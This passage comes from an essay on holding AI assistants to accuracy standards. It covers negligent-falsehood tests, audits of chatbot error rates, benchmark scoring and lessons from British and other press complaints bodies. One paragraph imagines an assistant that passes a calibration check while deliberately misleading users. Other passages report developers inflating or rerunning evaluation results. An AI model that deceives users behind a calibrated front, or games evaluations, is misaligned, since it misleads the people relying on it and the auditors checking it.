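Under the FCC's test, the developer is not in breach because nobody meant to mislead the voter. Finding a breach would require evidence such as an internal message ordering the assistant to give false closing times.

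Under the negligent-falsehood standard, the developer is in breach if other assistants with web search would have given the voter the right time or told her to check. The verdict would be the same if she had voted at noon and not lost her ballot. But if a local newspaper had built an election guide on the model and supplied an old timetable, the newspaper would be at fault rather than the developer. If the election office's own page had wrongly given 9 pm, nobody would be at fault, because the assistant had good reason to trust it.

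Only the Editors' Code and the negligent-falsehood standard clearly hold the developer responsible. Judging a breach of the Editors' Code depends much on records the developer holds, whereas an outsider can test for negligent falsehood by putting the same question to rival assistants. The negligent-falsehood standard is therefore better when the developer is unwilling to cooperate with the enforcer.

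### Hard cases

**Contested science.** Evans and colleagues would penalise confident answers but allow hedged ones on questions where informed people reasonably disagree, such as how minimum wages affect employment. An assistant could suggest that the Earth is flat if it made clear that almost every scientist disagrees. IPSO ruled similarly in a case described by Press Gazette. A newspaper was entitled to report a climate scientist's criticisms of a study on global warming, but it breached Clause 1 by presenting them misleadingly.

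One objection is that assistants would hedge everything to stay safe. Evans and colleagues reply that users find constant caveats irritating and will choose assistants that avoid them. That is only partly reassuring, since a company facing a heavy enough penalty would accept losing some customers. Another objection is that a skilful persuader can mislead people with hedged claims too. To address this, they suggest requiring an assistant to state the consensus whenever its own claims depart from it.

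Evaluators can't check a prediction against the facts when an assistant makes it, but they can compare it with their own estimate. To estimate the chance of rain on a given day next year, they would look at what is usual for the season. If their estimate is 30% and the benchmark's is 60%, an assistant that gives 45% is not negligent, because its estimate is closer to theirs than the benchmark's is.

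Checking whether things that an assistant calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time might seem simpler, but an assistant could pass this test while misleading people. It could give 90% to nine claims it knows to be true and one it knows to be false, slightly understating its confidence in the true ones and greatly overstating it in the false one. Promises need a separate rule. If an assistant promises to do something and then fails to, Evans and colleagues would probably call the promise negligent unless something unexpected prevented it.

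**Misleading omission** is the biggest gap in the negligent-falsehood standard. An assistant that makes only true statements passes, even if it has chosen them to mislead. The Editors' Code does better because it covers "misleading or distorted" information. The *Herne Bay Gazette* printed a genuine photograph of a teenager holding up a wine glass, under a headline about a "boozy trip" shortly before she went to prison for causing death by drink-driving. Her mother said the glass held Coca-Cola. IPSO upheld the complaint because the headline made readers think she had drunk alcohol, and the photograph did not show whether she had.

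Evans and colleagues left statements that are true but misleading out of their basic standard because they are hard to define precisely. They rely instead on follow-up questions. For example, a user can ask whether a day of her own research would change her mind, and a truthful assistant must answer correctly or decline. This helps users who are already suspicious, but people who have been skilfully misled usually don't suspect it. IPSO's rulings suggest that an adjudicator can judge misleading statements case by case, so it would be better for the standard to cover them, even though developers would find it less predictable.

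**Role play.** A pirate's boasts in a story are not falsehoods if the user knows it is a story. But developers could excuse real falsehoods as fiction. Evans and colleagues would excuse only what the user would still take as part of the story, so a false claim made a week later wouldn't be covered. If the user breaks off to ask the pirate how much paracetamol is safe, the answer has to be accurate.

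British newspapers have tried similar defences. The *Sun* argued that readers would not take its headline "Queen Backs Brexit" literally, but IPSO found nothing on the page to suggest that it was hyperbole. The *National* made up tweets for a light-hearted video about myths of Scottish independence, and breached the Code because it didn't tell viewers that it had written the tweets itself.

An assistant that repeats an expert view later proved wrong is not negligent if the evidence supported that view at the time. The harder case is an assistant that contradicts the experts, is penalized and turns out to be right. Evans and colleagues would have evaluators keep reviewing their rulings, avoid relying heavily on precedent and reverse penalties where they can. Critics might reply that developers would meanwhile keep their assistants from contradicting experts, and mistaken views would last longer.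 Letting assistants disagree tentatively reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

Whoever writes the standard must also decide what a developer should do when it learns that an answer was wrong. Mail Online wrongly reported that Dyson, the appliance maker, would no longer be a British-registered firm. IPSO accepted that it was reasonable to rely on an unchallenged report from a respected news agency, but the publisher still breached the Code because it did not offer to correct the mistake. Evans and colleagues suggest testing whether an assistant admits a mistake when a user questions it. A duty to correct would go further, and developers that keep logs could often carry it out.

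### When balance conflicts with accuracy

Suppose a student asks an assistant whether humans evolved from earlier species. If the assistant gives half its reply to evolution and half to intelligent design, every sentence may be true, because some people believe each account. But the student could conclude that the evidence is evenly divided. A rule against misleading statements would forbid this reply, even though a strict rule of balance would require it.

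The reverse conflict is also possible. If an adjudicator decides that one side of the minimum-wage debate is simply inaccurate, assistants will stop presenting a view that reasonable economists hold.

Ofcom avoids the worst of this by requiring only "due" impartiality, so broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time or include an alternative viewpoint in every news story. It also advises them to be careful with unequivocal statements on contentious issues. For assistants, the simplest solution is to put accuracy first and require balance only on questions where evaluators would penalise a confident answer from either side. This would require an opposing view in an answer about the minimum wage, but not in one about evolution.

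Someone still has to decide which questions are open, and a government would have good reason to want to control that decision. An enforceable standard could weaken that motive by penalising only overconfident claims and not requiring balance. An assistant could then give a one-sided account of a political dispute without breaking the rule, as long as the account was accurate and suitably hedged.

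## Measuring how often assistants are wrong

An enforcer can't see most breaches of an accuracy standard, because assistants reply in private conversations. Researchers therefore put their own questions to assistants and mark the answers. The error rates they have published since 2025 range from a few per cent to more than 60%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they asked and what they counted as an error.

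### Audits of news answers

One of the largest audits was a joint project of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not chosen to cause errors. 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

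The journalists found a "significant" issue, broadly one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers. That figure, which made the headlines, includes missing context and bad sourcing as well as falsehood. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, with the four assistants ranging from 18% to 22%. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, largely because of Gemini. Many of the factual errors were statements that were no longer true. For example, Copilot named Francis as the current pope in a reply that also gave the date of his death.

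The audit has some weaknesses as a template for an enforcer. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, which most users don't do. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for readers, and the EBU (2025) and its members were pressing regulators to act. These conflicts of interest don't make the marks wrong, but a developer facing a fine would certainly raise them. The models tested are also now old, since ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time.

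The BBC had done a smaller round in December 2024, so it could compare its own results over time. Significant issues of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, which is probably too large a drop to be due to chance. Significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be due to chance with samples that small. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

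The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested a narrower task in early 2025, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, although an ordinary Google search found the original article in the first three results every time. The tools seldom declined to answer, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. This is a good test of citation, but it doesn't show much about how often assistants are wrong about the world, since few people use one to trace a paragraph back to its headline.

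### Audits from 2026

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined whether assistants give the same answer twice. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and marked the replies to 22 of the questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes gave old policies or figures as current, and several stated rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. An auditor who asks each question only once would not detect whether a chatbot's accuracy changes from day to day.

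In a separate analysis published on 28 August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave it misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about them. These examples prove that the problem exists, but calculating an error rate also requires counting the correct answers.

Some auditors test assistants only on falsehoods that somebody is actively spreading. In July 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral. The other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six popular chatbots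 debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots failed less often than traditional search engines, which were counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links did.

This comparison with search is more useful than the score, because a regulator that drove people from assistants back to search could leave them worse informed, at least on this kind of question.

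NewsGuard's own audits gave worse results, though they tested different claims and more chatbots. According to NewsGuard, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In January 2026, eleven chatbots tested on ten false claims repeated them more than 28% of the time (NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026)). These rates measure how well chatbots resist rumours, and would be far too high as estimates of how often they get ordinary questions wrong.

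The measured error rate depends just as much on what is counted. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a May 2026 study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so a newspaper could truthfully report either figure.

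Audits also go out of date quickly. In 2026 researchers reported that half of chatbots' answers to health questions were somewhat or highly problematic, but they had asked the questions in February 2025 (BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*). By the time such a result appears, the developer can reply that it has replaced the model.

### Scores for the newest models

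Automated benchmarks are faster. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one, and scores nothing if it declines to answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets 0. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above 0.

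Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The improvement is larger than it looks, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Since its net score was 46, it must have got about 22% wrong and declined or been only partly right on the other 10%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not correct. Carbon's rate was 11%, which together with its net score of 54 implies about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined or partly right. So Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it usually guessed when it didn't have the correct answer, and it gave roughly four or five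 times as many wrong answers.

These scores measure recall on difficult questions. An assistant with web search should be right much more often when asked what time the post office closes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is at the other extreme, with questions that nobody should get wrong. It tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, grouped in families of four similar ones. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed every time across a family. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came top, followed by its GPT-6.2 Sol and then Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The drop is unsurprising, because a model that is right 97% of the time on each independent try will get four in a row right only 89% of the time.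 Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved reading an image, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam, so the exam is a better guide to consistency than to factual knowledge.

Developers also publish their own figures. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that a few hours later the page gave 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol, and that the original figures were back by the next day. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and set-up. That may well be true, but a variation of a few points could be as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's technical documentation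 did not even give the number of test questions.

### Error rates in newspapers

Newspapers make plenty of mistakes too. Researchers usually count them by sending a published story to the people named in it and asking what is wrong. Mitchell Charnley did this with three Minneapolis dailies in *Preliminary Notes on a Study of Newspaper Accuracy* (1936), and the sources found errors in 46% of the stories. For a much larger study, *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 sources cited in 14 American papers, and they found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories.

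Some of those complaints were about emphasis or missing context. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports factual errors in 48% of stories in the American papers, 52% in Italian papers and 60% in Swiss ones.

By coincidence, the journalists found at least a minor inaccuracy in 48% of the assistants' answers, if one adds up the marks that the EBU published for each assistant. The two figures can't show whether assistants were as accurate as newspapers in 2025, because different graders were looking at different things. A source knows his own age, job title and exact words, and will notice mistakes that no outside journalist could. He may also call a story wrong because it made him look bad. The newspaper studies covered local reporting, where reporters had to find out the facts themselves, while the assistants were mostly summarising what reporters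 had already published. Stories and answers may also differ in how many factual statements they contain, and a text with more of them has more chances to be wrong. A proper comparison would need the same graders to mark single claims from both newspapers and assistants, on the same subjects.

*Setting the Record Straight* (Maier, 2007) followed up 1,220 stories from ten American newspapers in which sources had found factual errors. The papers had corrected about 2% of them. This is worrying for anyone designing an enforcement regime, because the mistakes were public and people who knew the truth had read them. Assistants reply in private, so an enforcer that waits for complaints will see very few of their errors.

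### How many answers an audit needs

An auditor doesn't have to read every answer to estimate an error rate. For a random sample of n answers and an error rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a random sample of 3,000 answers has an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 4.2% and 5.8%. The margin is almost the same whether the assistant gives a million answers in total or a billion.

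Ranking two assistants is harder, because both estimates are uncertain. Suppose one is wrong 5% of the time and the other 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs the following number of answers from each:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700.

Few audits of news answers come near this sample size. NPR and NewsGuard had 30 answers from each chatbot, which gives a margin of about 15 points either way. That is enough to show that chatbots usually resisted propaganda, but not which of two similar chatbots did better. An enforcer that also wanted separate rates for health, law and elections in each of five languages would need 15 samples of the larger size, or about 100,000 answers per assistant.

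The formulas also assume that answers are independent. The EBU's 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, and some questions were much harder than others. Setting sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An auditor who asks the trade-war question 90 times therefore learns little about how assistants handle other questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of just 0.05, the 2,709 answers provide only as much information about news questions in general as about 500 independent answers would. Unless the auditor is testing consistency, it is better to ask 3,000 questions once each than 30 questions a hundred times each.

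Sampling works however many answers an assistant gives, but ruling on every error is impractical. Suppose an assistant gives 100 million factual answers a day, which is plausible for a product with over a billion users. An error rate of 1% would be excellent by the standards of any audit so far, but would still mean a million errors a day. At ten minutes per error, ruling on them all would take about 21,000 officials working eight hours a day without a break. No press council or court handles nearly that many cases. An enforcer can't achieve a low error rate by ruling on errors one at a time, but it can rule on a few serious ones and use sampling for the rest.

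### How measurement goes wrong

Graders disagree even after training. In the EBU audit, the share of answers marked as having a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster marked about 120 answers, so if their results had differed only by chance, most should have been within nine percentage points of the average. Assistants may be worse in some languages, but the EBU accepts that some of the spread probably comes from graders interpreting the marking scheme differently, despite written and video briefings.

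Measuring errors is difficult partly because an answer can be half right. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph, it added that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count that as a debunk. Google, however, objected to the grading, saying that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links. NPR's decision also seems right to me under the negligent-falsehood standard, since the false attribution came first and was stated without qualification.

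Human graders can't mark 100,000 answers quickly, so auditors will want AI models to do it. Models also disagree. Feedbagel's *Study Finds 67% Disagreement Rate Among Top AI Models on Real-World Fact-Checks* describes a test in which five leading models judged 1,000 claims that people had submitted for checking, and disagreed on two-thirds of them. Better models have since replaced those five, but even a good grader can overstate the error rate when errors are rare. If an assistant is wrong 1% of the time, and the grader catches every error but also wrongly flags 2% of the correct answers, the measured error rate will be about 3%, and two-thirds of the flagged answers will actually be correct. People would have to recheck the flagged answers before anyone paid a fine.

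Developers can also improve the score without improving the assistant. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google also updated some of its responses. A regulator would want known errors fixed, but fixing them makes the same questions useless for the next round of testing. Companies can rerun a test under different conditions and publish the best result. Forlini notes that OpenAI described its announced scores as the maximum at any level of effort, so users may get worse results. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted that the company had "fudged" results for its Llama 4 model.

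Keeping test questions secret is the obvious way to stop developers from training on them. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models in October 2026 the average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points. Developers had apparently not trained much on the public questions. They would have much more reason to if a fine depended on the result, so an enforcer should write new questions for each round and ask them from ordinary accounts.

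An assistant can also lower its error rate by declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the same benchmark (Artificial Analysis). It is far more likely that the model declined almost every question it couldn't answer than that it had more knowledge than much larger models.

NewsGuard's figures show the same effect in reverse. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard figures that the EBU quotes. The share of good answers, which neither declined the question nor repeated the falsehood, therefore rose from 51% to 65%. Whether that was progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than none, and readers can't judge that from an audit that publishes only one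 of these numbers.

Most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Kalai and three colleagues argued in 2025 that this scoring helps hallucination persist, because developers tune their models to do well on such tests. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering and 0 from declining. It should answer only if

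p > k/(1 + k).

If the penalty k for a wrong answer is 0, the model should always guess. With k = 1, as in AA-Omniscience, it should answer only when its confidence is above 50%, and with k = 9, only when its confidence is above 90%. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question so that the model can apply the right confidence threshold.

The size of the penalty can change which model scores higher. Given the approximate shares of right and wrong answers worked out above, the two models would score as follows.

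| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the models might behave differently if they were told about a heavier penalty. An enforcer still has to choose a value of k, which can vary by subject. A penalty of 1 may be fine for film trivia. But an assistant that answers whenever it is 51% sure is dangerous when the question is about drug doses or polling hours, so the penalty there should be high enough to make it look the answer up or say that it doesn't know.

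## Codes and complaints bodies in the press

Self-regulation means an industry makes and enforces its own rules. British newspapers have tried it since 1953 and are now on their third complaints body, IPSO, which began work in 2014. AI companies could adopt self-regulation quickly because it needs no new law, but whether they should depends on how well it has worked for newspapers.

### How a complaint to IPSO works

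If a newspaper prints a false crime figure, any reader can complain to IPSO, which accepts complaints from anyone about a significant inaccuracy on a general point of fact. According to IPSO's *Our complaints process*, the reader has four months from publication to complain, or up to twelve if the article is still online. If the article is about a particular person, IPSO considers that person's position before deciding whether to investigate someone else's complaint. It can't consider some foreign stories that three large groups, Reach, News UK and Associated, publish only online.

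When a reader complains about an article, IPSO's staff first decide whether it might have breached the Editors' Code. If she hears nothing within 21 days, the staff have closed her case, though she can ask for a review. If they see a possible breach, they normally pass her complaint to the editor, who has up to 28 days to settle it with her. IPSO says it does this because editors can offer things IPSO can't order, such as an apology or a follow-up story.

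If the complainant and the newspaper don't settle, a complaints officer questions both sides and keeps trying to mediate. If that fails, the Complaints Committee rules, using evidence that both sides have seen. When it upholds a complaint, it can make the newspaper print a correction or the committee's critical judgment, and it decides the wording, size and position. It can't require an apology. IPSO doesn't charge complainants or get them compensation, but its *Complaints FAQs* mentions a separate arbitration scheme in which people with legal claims can win up to £60,000.

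Complaints that raised a possible breach took 81 days on average in 2025, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025*. Sparkes and Chivers (2026) say in *Untrusted and unaccountable*, a post for the campaign group Hacked Off, that a formal ruling takes five to six months. Both figures may be right, since many complaints end before a ruling. Either wait would be far too long to address a false statement about an election next week.

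IPSO's complaints process can deal with a definite factual claim. In January 2025 the *Daily Telegraph* reported on its front page that one in twelve people in London was an illegal migrant, relying on a study for the water company Thames Water. The figure came from a bad calculation, and IPSO upheld complaints against the article, as well as a *Telegraph* comment piece and a *Daily Mail* article that repeated the claim.

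### What happened to 6,534 complaints

Press Gazette gives these figures from IPSO's annual report for 2025.

| Stage or outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Received | 6,534 |
| Investigated | 555 |
| – set aside in favour of a "lead" complaint on the same matter | 191 |
| – resolved with the complainant | 193 |
| – not pursued by the complainant | 56 |
| – not upheld | 62 |
| – upheld | 53 |

More than three-quarters of all complaints, or roughly 5,000, cited accuracy. The figures for rulings don't separate accuracy from privacy, harassment and the rest of the Code, so at most 53 accuracy complaints were upheld.

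Critics usually cite the share of complaints that IPSO upholds, about 1%, but it is a poor measure because the number of complaints depends on how many people are angry about the same article. Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, asked in March 2026 whether the figure was so low because everything in the press was true or because the system "needs to be more robust" (Shipton, *Pushback as Culture Secretary criticises press regulator*). In 2025 *The Spectator* drew 469 complaints about seven articles. In 2026 IPSO received 25,000 complaints about coverage of the head of London's Southbank Centre and suspected that AI had written some of them (Press Gazette, *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints*). IPSO's committee upheld 53 of the 115 complaints it ruled on in 2025, or 46%.

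IPSO's preferred figure, that 68% of investigations ended favourably for the complainant, is no better. IPSO appears to have added the 53 upheld and 193 resolved complaints and divided by 364, the number investigated after removing the 191 set-aside complaints. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) puts the same outcomes at less than 4% of all complaints recorded. That calculation is correct, although the panel is not a neutral observer. It oversees the system that was Parliament's response to earlier press scandals, which IPSO has declined to join.

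More worryingly, many complaints end without anyone deciding whether the newspaper broke the Code. Sparkes and Chivers count 3,785 that IPSO dismissed at the first stage and almost a thousand that complainants did not pursue. Some of the people who did not pursue their complaints may have been satisfied with the editor's reply, but others probably gave up. Even when a settlement satisfies the complainant, it can leave other readers and editors without a ruling.

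### The fine that IPSO has never imposed

IPSO has never fined a publisher, or even opened the standards investigation that has to come before a fine. It came closest with the *Jewish Chronicle*, a weekly newspaper.

In 2019 IPSO noticed a pattern of upheld complaints against the Jewish Chronicle. A group of complainants asked for a standards investigation in 2021. IPSO chose training and a later review instead, and the group replied that members would conclude "no behaviour by them could ever be bad enough" to prompt an investigation (quoted in Press Gazette's *Jewish Chronicle faces calls to be first subject IPSO standards investigation* (2021)). The paper's record then improved, and IPSO upheld no complaints against it in 2024.

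In September 2024, however, Israeli and British media reported that a freelance contributor to the Jewish Chronicle had fabricated articles about the war in Gaza. He had drawn heavily on what he described as confidential Israeli security sources. The paper removed the articles and apologised. IPSO's board spent several months considering whether to open a standards investigation and again decided against it, according to *IPSO statement on editorial practices at the Jewish Chronicle*, reprinted by InPublishing. The board reasoned that the paper had acted quickly, explained what went wrong and tightened its checks on freelances.

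That is a defensible way to treat a publisher that cooperates. But the paper's clean record in 2024 shows that the number of upheld complaints is a poor measure of accuracy. Readers couldn't check what an anonymous security source had said, so they had little to complain about. People who ask an AI assistant about something they don't already know are in much the same position.

Wragg, a professor of media law at Leeds, explains the missing fines less charitably in *Professor Arday, IPSO, and the press*, arguing that IPSO "cannot afford to enforce its own rules" because members who disliked a penalty could leave. IPSO could answer that mediation and training prevent the serious breaches that would justify a fine. The public record isn't enough to establish which explanation is true, but Wragg's has a precedent.

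### How the Press Complaints Commission failed

IPSO's predecessor, the Press Complaints Commission (PCC), opened in 1991. Publishers paid for it, serving editors sat on it, and it could not fine newspapers or compel anyone to give evidence.

A complaints body that relies on the accused for its evidence can end up clearing someone who lies to it, as the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) showed in its handling of phone hacking. In 2007 a court jailed the royal editor of the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, for intercepting voicemail messages. The PCC did not question the paper's editor, Andy Coulson, because he had resigned. Two years later *The Guardian* reported that phone hacking at the paper had gone much further. The PCC put questions to the paper, largely accepted its answers, and reported that it had found no evidence of being misled. It withdrew the report in 2011, after the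 scale of the hacking became clear.

The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) did little better on accuracy. After three-year-old Madeleine McCann disappeared in 2007, the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Star* and their Sunday editions repeatedly and falsely suggested that her parents had caused her death. In 2008 the papers apologised on their front pages and paid £550,000 because the parents had taken legal action. The editor of the *Daily Express* sat on the PCC while his paper was printing these stories.

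Northern & Shell, which owned the Daily Express and the Daily Star, stopped paying for the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in early 2011, and the PCC stopped handling complaints about the company's titles. Readers of the two national dailies then had no outside body to complain to, and the company suffered no legal disadvantage.

Lord Justice Leveson, the judge who led the public inquiry into the hacking scandal, reported in November 2012 that the Press Complaints Commission had never really been a regulator. He proposed that the industry set up an independent body, that a second body check it against published criteria, and that the law give publishers a reason to join. The government created the Press Recognition Panel to do the checking. In 2013 Parliament passed a rule under which a publisher that had not joined an approved regulator would usually have had to pay both sides' legal costs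 when sued, even if it won.

Newspapers objected that under the rule they could print the truth, prove it in court and still have to pay. The objection was serious, because the rule would have penalised accurate reporting as well as false reporting. No government brought the rule into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Without it, large publishers had little reason to accept outside approval. The Press Recognition Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025) confirms that Impress is the only approved regulator. Most major publishers do not belong to it.

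### Publishers that never joined

The United States tried a national press council only once. The National News Council opened in 1973 with money from charitable foundations. It investigated complaints about national news organisations, and its only sanction was to publish its findings. That sanction could have worked if newspapers had printed findings against themselves, because their readers would have learned of the errors.

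*The New York Times* refused to cooperate with the National News Council from the start. Its publisher, Arthur Ochs Sulzberger, regarded the voluntary council as a form of regulation and feared it would encourage the government to go further. Other leading papers also stayed away, and many that tolerated the council gave its findings little space. Few members of the public knew it existed. Its funding made it independent of publishers, but they also lost nothing by ignoring it. The council closed in 1984.

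In Britain, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) covers most large newspaper groups, but *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, *The Independent* and the *Evening Standard* handle complaints themselves, according to Press Gazette. These papers aren't necessarily less accurate than IPSO's members. *The Guardian* has long had a readers' editor who publishes corrections, and some IPSO members break its code repeatedly. But a reader who disagrees with one of these four papers' decisions can't take the complaint to a body outside the paper's control.

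### Councils with legal backing

Denmark's Media Liability Act of 1991 created a Press Council whose chair must be a lawyer and, in practice, is a senior judge. Coverage is compulsory for licensed broadcasters and for newspapers and magazines that appear at least twice a year. Websites can choose to register, and those that do share the press's legal privileges, such as protection for confidential sources.

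The council can order an editor to publish its decision prominently and without comment. An editor who refuses commits an offence, punishable by a fine or up to four months in prison. The council can't award damages or fine a publisher for the inaccurate story itself, which gives editors less reason to avoid risky but important stories.

The Danish system is stricter than IPSO about who can complain. A complainant normally needs a legal interest in the case, which in practice means that the story must concern them. A false statistic about migrants or vaccines may therefore have no eligible complainant, unless the council takes up the matter itself. Most errors that AI assistants make are similar, in that they don't concern a particular person who could complain.

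Ireland kept press council membership voluntary but gave members a possible advantage in defamation cases. Its Press Council and Press Ombudsman began work in 2008, and the Defamation Act 2009 gave the council legal recognition. The Act requires the council to be independent, with a majority of directors who represent the public. A publisher sued over a story of public interest could argue that printing it was fair and reasonable. In judging that defence, the court could consider whether the publisher belonged to the council and how well it had followed the council's code. A non-member could still show that it followed equivalent standards, so membership brought only a modest benefit. Unlike the British costs rule, the Irish provision rewarded careful conduct and did not make the winner of a case pay costs.

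Publishers can also win under the Irish system. In May 2026 the council considered an appeal by the *Irish Independent* against an Ombudsman's decision. The Press Council of Ireland's *Appeal No. 2474/2026* (2026) records that the Ombudsman had relied partly on points the complainant had not raised. Limiting the Ombudsman to the complainant's own points is procedurally fair, but it leaves ordinary complainants to find every fault in an article themselves.

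| Body | Who it covers | Can a publisher stay out? | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| National News Council | National news organisations, if they cooperated | Yes | Publicity |
| PCC | Publishers that paid | Yes | A critical ruling that the paper had to print |
| IPSO | Most large British newspaper groups | Yes | A fine of up to £1 million, never used |
| Irish Press Council | Member publications | Yes, at some disadvantage in court | A critical decision that the member must print |
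| Danish Press Council | Print media and licensed broadcasters, plus websites that register | Only unregistered websites | An order to publish, with criminal penalties for refusal |

### What journalists say influences them

MediaAcT, an EU-funded research project on media accountability, conducted the largest comparative survey on the question. In 2011 and 2012, Susanne Fengler of TU Dortmund University and her colleagues surveyed 1,762 journalists in twelve European countries and in Jordan and Tunisia. They asked how much various institutions affected journalists' behaviour and to whom journalists felt responsible.

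Journalists said they felt responsible above all to their own conscience. They thought press councils had a moderate effect at best, and gave more weight to the law and their own newsroom's rules. Finnish journalists were an exception and rated their council's influence highly. That council is voluntary but covers almost all the country's news media. This suggests that a council may not need a statute if nearly all news outlets belong to it and journalists take its rulings seriously.

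This evidence is about reputation rather than accuracy. Journalists may overstate the role of conscience, since few people like to say that they behave well because they fear being sued. No one has shown that countries with stronger press councils have more accurate newspapers. In the comparison by Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, Swiss stories had factual errors more often than American ones, although Switzerland has a national press council and the United States doesn't. The two countries differ in too many other ways to blame the council, but the result doesn't support the idea that having one is enough to make newspapers accurate.

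The survey is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy a press council for AI. Rulings change newsrooms partly because reporters dread being named in them. A ruling against an assistant would instead have to make the developer's managers worry about cost or embarrassment.

### How to recognise a weak body

Coverage seems to matter most. The Danish council has it by law and the Finnish one by custom, while the National News Council never had it and the PCC lost part of it when a single owner left. Coverage would be harder to maintain for AI than for newspapers. So few companies run the most popular assistants that if one left a voluntary scheme, hundreds of millions of users could lose its protection at once. Each company could therefore bargain hard over the rules before agreeing to stay.

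Who funds a complaints body matters less than whether the funder can withdraw the money. Danish media fund their press council, but a newspaper can't escape the council's rulings by refusing to contribute. A complaints body for AI would have similar security if companies had to pay a levy or signed a contract they couldn't leave while a case was open.

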